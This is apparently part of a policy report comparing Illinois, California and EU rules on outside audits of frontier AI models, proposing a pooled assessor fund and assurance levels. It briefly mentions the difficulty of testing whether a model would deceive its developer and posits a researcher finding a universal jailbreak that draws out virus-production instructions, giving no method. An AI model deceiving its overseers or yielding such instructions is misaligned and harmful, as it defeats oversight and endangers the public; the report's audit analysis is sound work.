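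The company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote, so an evaluator's finding does not by itself require a fix. If the company decides the risks are unacceptable, it must reduce them before proceeding, or restrict or withdraw the model. It must also tell the AI Office how outside evaluators influenced the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act by demanding information, access to a model or a recall.

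| | Illinois | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies use an outside assessor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Signatories must, with exceptions |
| Who pays? | The company | The company, if it wants an assessment | Access is free after release; evaluators' pay is not covered |
| Who chooses? | The company | The company | The company, using published criteria after release |
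| What access is guaranteed? | Materials needed for the audit | None | "Appropriate" access before release, specified versions afterwards |
| Does a finding compel a fix? | No, but the state can fine a company for breaking its framework | No | Only if the company or the Commission acts on it |

### Separating the payer from the assessor

Illinois and California ban assessor fees that depend on the result, but both let the company choose its assessor. An Illinois company could hire a different auditor every year until it found a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

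They propose a compulsory fund modelled partly on American drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they can't choose a friendlier regulator. The AI fund would work as follows:

1. An oversight body decides which assessors are qualified for which kinds of work.
2. AI companies pay into a fund that neither they nor the assessors control.
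3. Assessors bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the tests and the access they need.
4. The fund's administrator rules out inadequate plans, compares the cost of the rest and assigns the work. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays the assessor for completing agreed stages, whatever the result.

If a company withheld evidence, the dispute would go to an arbitrator. The assessor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by refusing to answer.

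A voluntary fund would be less secure than one required by law. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for any further funding.

Suppose a compulsory fund covers five companies and needs $60 million a year. Ten assessments, two for each company, cost $4 million each. Another $10 million goes into a reserve for repeat tests and emergencies, and the last $10 million pays for research into better methods, training, public reports and administration. Kalkar and colleagues would take workload and complexity into account when setting fees, but this example uses only revenue. If the companies earn $100 billion between them, the fund needs 0.06 percent of it:

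| Company | Annual revenue | Payment at 0.06 percent | Payment if all paid equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $24 million | $12 million |
| B | $30 billion | $18 million | $12 million |
| C | $20 billion | $12 million | $12 million |
| D | $8 billion | $4.8 million | $12 million |
| E | $2 billion | $1.2 million | $12 million |

Company E would pay $1.2 million for assessments that cost $8 million, and the larger companies would cover the difference. Equal payments would be 0.6 percent of Company E's revenue but only 0.03 percent of Company A's.

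An assessor that criticised Company A would not lose its next contract, because Company A doesn't award the contracts. But the fund would depend heavily on Company A's money. If Company A refused to pay, the fund would lose $24 million. Even after spending its whole reserve, it would be $14 million short, the cost of three and a half assessments. The law would therefore have to make payment compulsory, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

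Illinois already has a small version of such a levy. From 2027, large developers must share the state's cost of administering the Act. Legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits, but the state would then need someone to assign the auditors.

Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at Humane Intelligence, which could compete for contracts from the fund they propose. The fund would still reduce a conflict of interest that the Illinois and California laws leave in place.

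### How much confidence an audit should give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and covers the organisation as a whole.
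- **AAL-3** takes fewer of the company's claims for granted, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Illinois law does not require a particular level. Auditors there will see confidential records and examine a company's internal controls, which resembles AAL-2, but they will check compliance with one law instead of the full range of risks.

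Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and former employees of a company to wait before auditing it. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but sets no waiting period, so an auditor could join a company soon after signing its audit report.

### Objections to compulsory assessment

Companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. DLA Piper (2026) thinks the laws are already becoming that standard. OpenAI's support suggests that it expects to find them tolerable, but doesn't prove that they are weak, since any company would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

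With a pooled fund, companies would no longer choose their assessors, but assessors would have to please the fund's administrator. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the administrator's power with published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns work and an annual audit of the fund. They also suggest that a nonprofit could oversee assessors, since government bodies are exposed to political change. The pressure on CAISSI makes that suggestion more persuasive.

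According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are also few qualified assessors, and they often share professional networks and beliefs about AI risk with the companies' staff. Illinois lets an auditing firm qualify partly by contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, which could bring in large accounting firms quickly. But the firms might all hire the same few experts.

A shortage of evaluators could weaken the EU's code, because a company that can't find one may go ahead without one. Training and certification would increase supply, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their expertise on one audit. Neither is likely to produce many experienced auditors by January 2028.

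Auditing methods are immature too. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is little agreement on how to test whether a model would deceive its developer. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so an annual audit would cover about six releases. Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in requirements as methods improve and requiring assessors to say when no reliable test exists. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases and incidents, and treating an audit as out of date once its assumptions no longer hold.

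Waiting for better methods would delay checks that auditors can already do. An auditor doesn't need a perfect test for deception to find out whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

Kalkar and colleagues' broadest complaint is that lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophes and neglected everyday harm. A chatbot that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would not meet Illinois's definition of a catastrophic risk. The EU code mentions discrimination among the risks companies should consider, but requires them to assess only four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

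Starting with the worst dangers is defensible when there are so few auditors. But even with plenty of auditors, a frontier model audit would not reveal how an employer's hiring tool treats applicants, because that also depends on how the employer uses the tool. Kalkar and colleagues propose that assessors examine such tools where people use them, and only when the possible harm is serious enough. Connecticut's pilot may be a better place to try this than Illinois, because the pilot covers AI systems and lets the state define the harms.

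### What an unaffiliated researcher gains

Suppose a researcher working alone at home finds a universal jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a dangerous virus. The researcher has an ordinary account and no agreement with the company that runs the chatbot.

In Illinois, the developer must publish a way for people to contact it, but the Act doesn't require it to answer. The public will also be able to report critical safety incidents to the state, which must review companies' reports but only "may" review the public's. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would probably not count as an incident. The Act's protection against retaliation covers only certain employees of the developer, so it would not stop the developer from suing an outside researcher or closing their account.

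The researcher might have more influence by showing that the company had misled the public. If the jailbreak showed that a safeguard promised in the company's framework was missing, the attorney general could investigate and seek a penalty. But the researcher could not sue under the Act, and would have to publish or report the evidence without knowing how the company would respond.

California's law helps a lone researcher even less. Its definition of an AI auditor includes individuals, so a lone researcher could in theory apply to become a designated organisation. But applicants have to document their qualifications and methods, and designation would not give the researcher access to a model or protection from a lawsuit.

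The EU code offers outside researchers more than the Illinois and California laws do, but only if a company selects them. Someone without a university post could apply and, if accepted, would receive free access to the model and protection from retaliation. A researcher who found a jailbreak before applying could not count on that protection. The code also lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of ways to monitor a model after release, but companies don't have to offer them.
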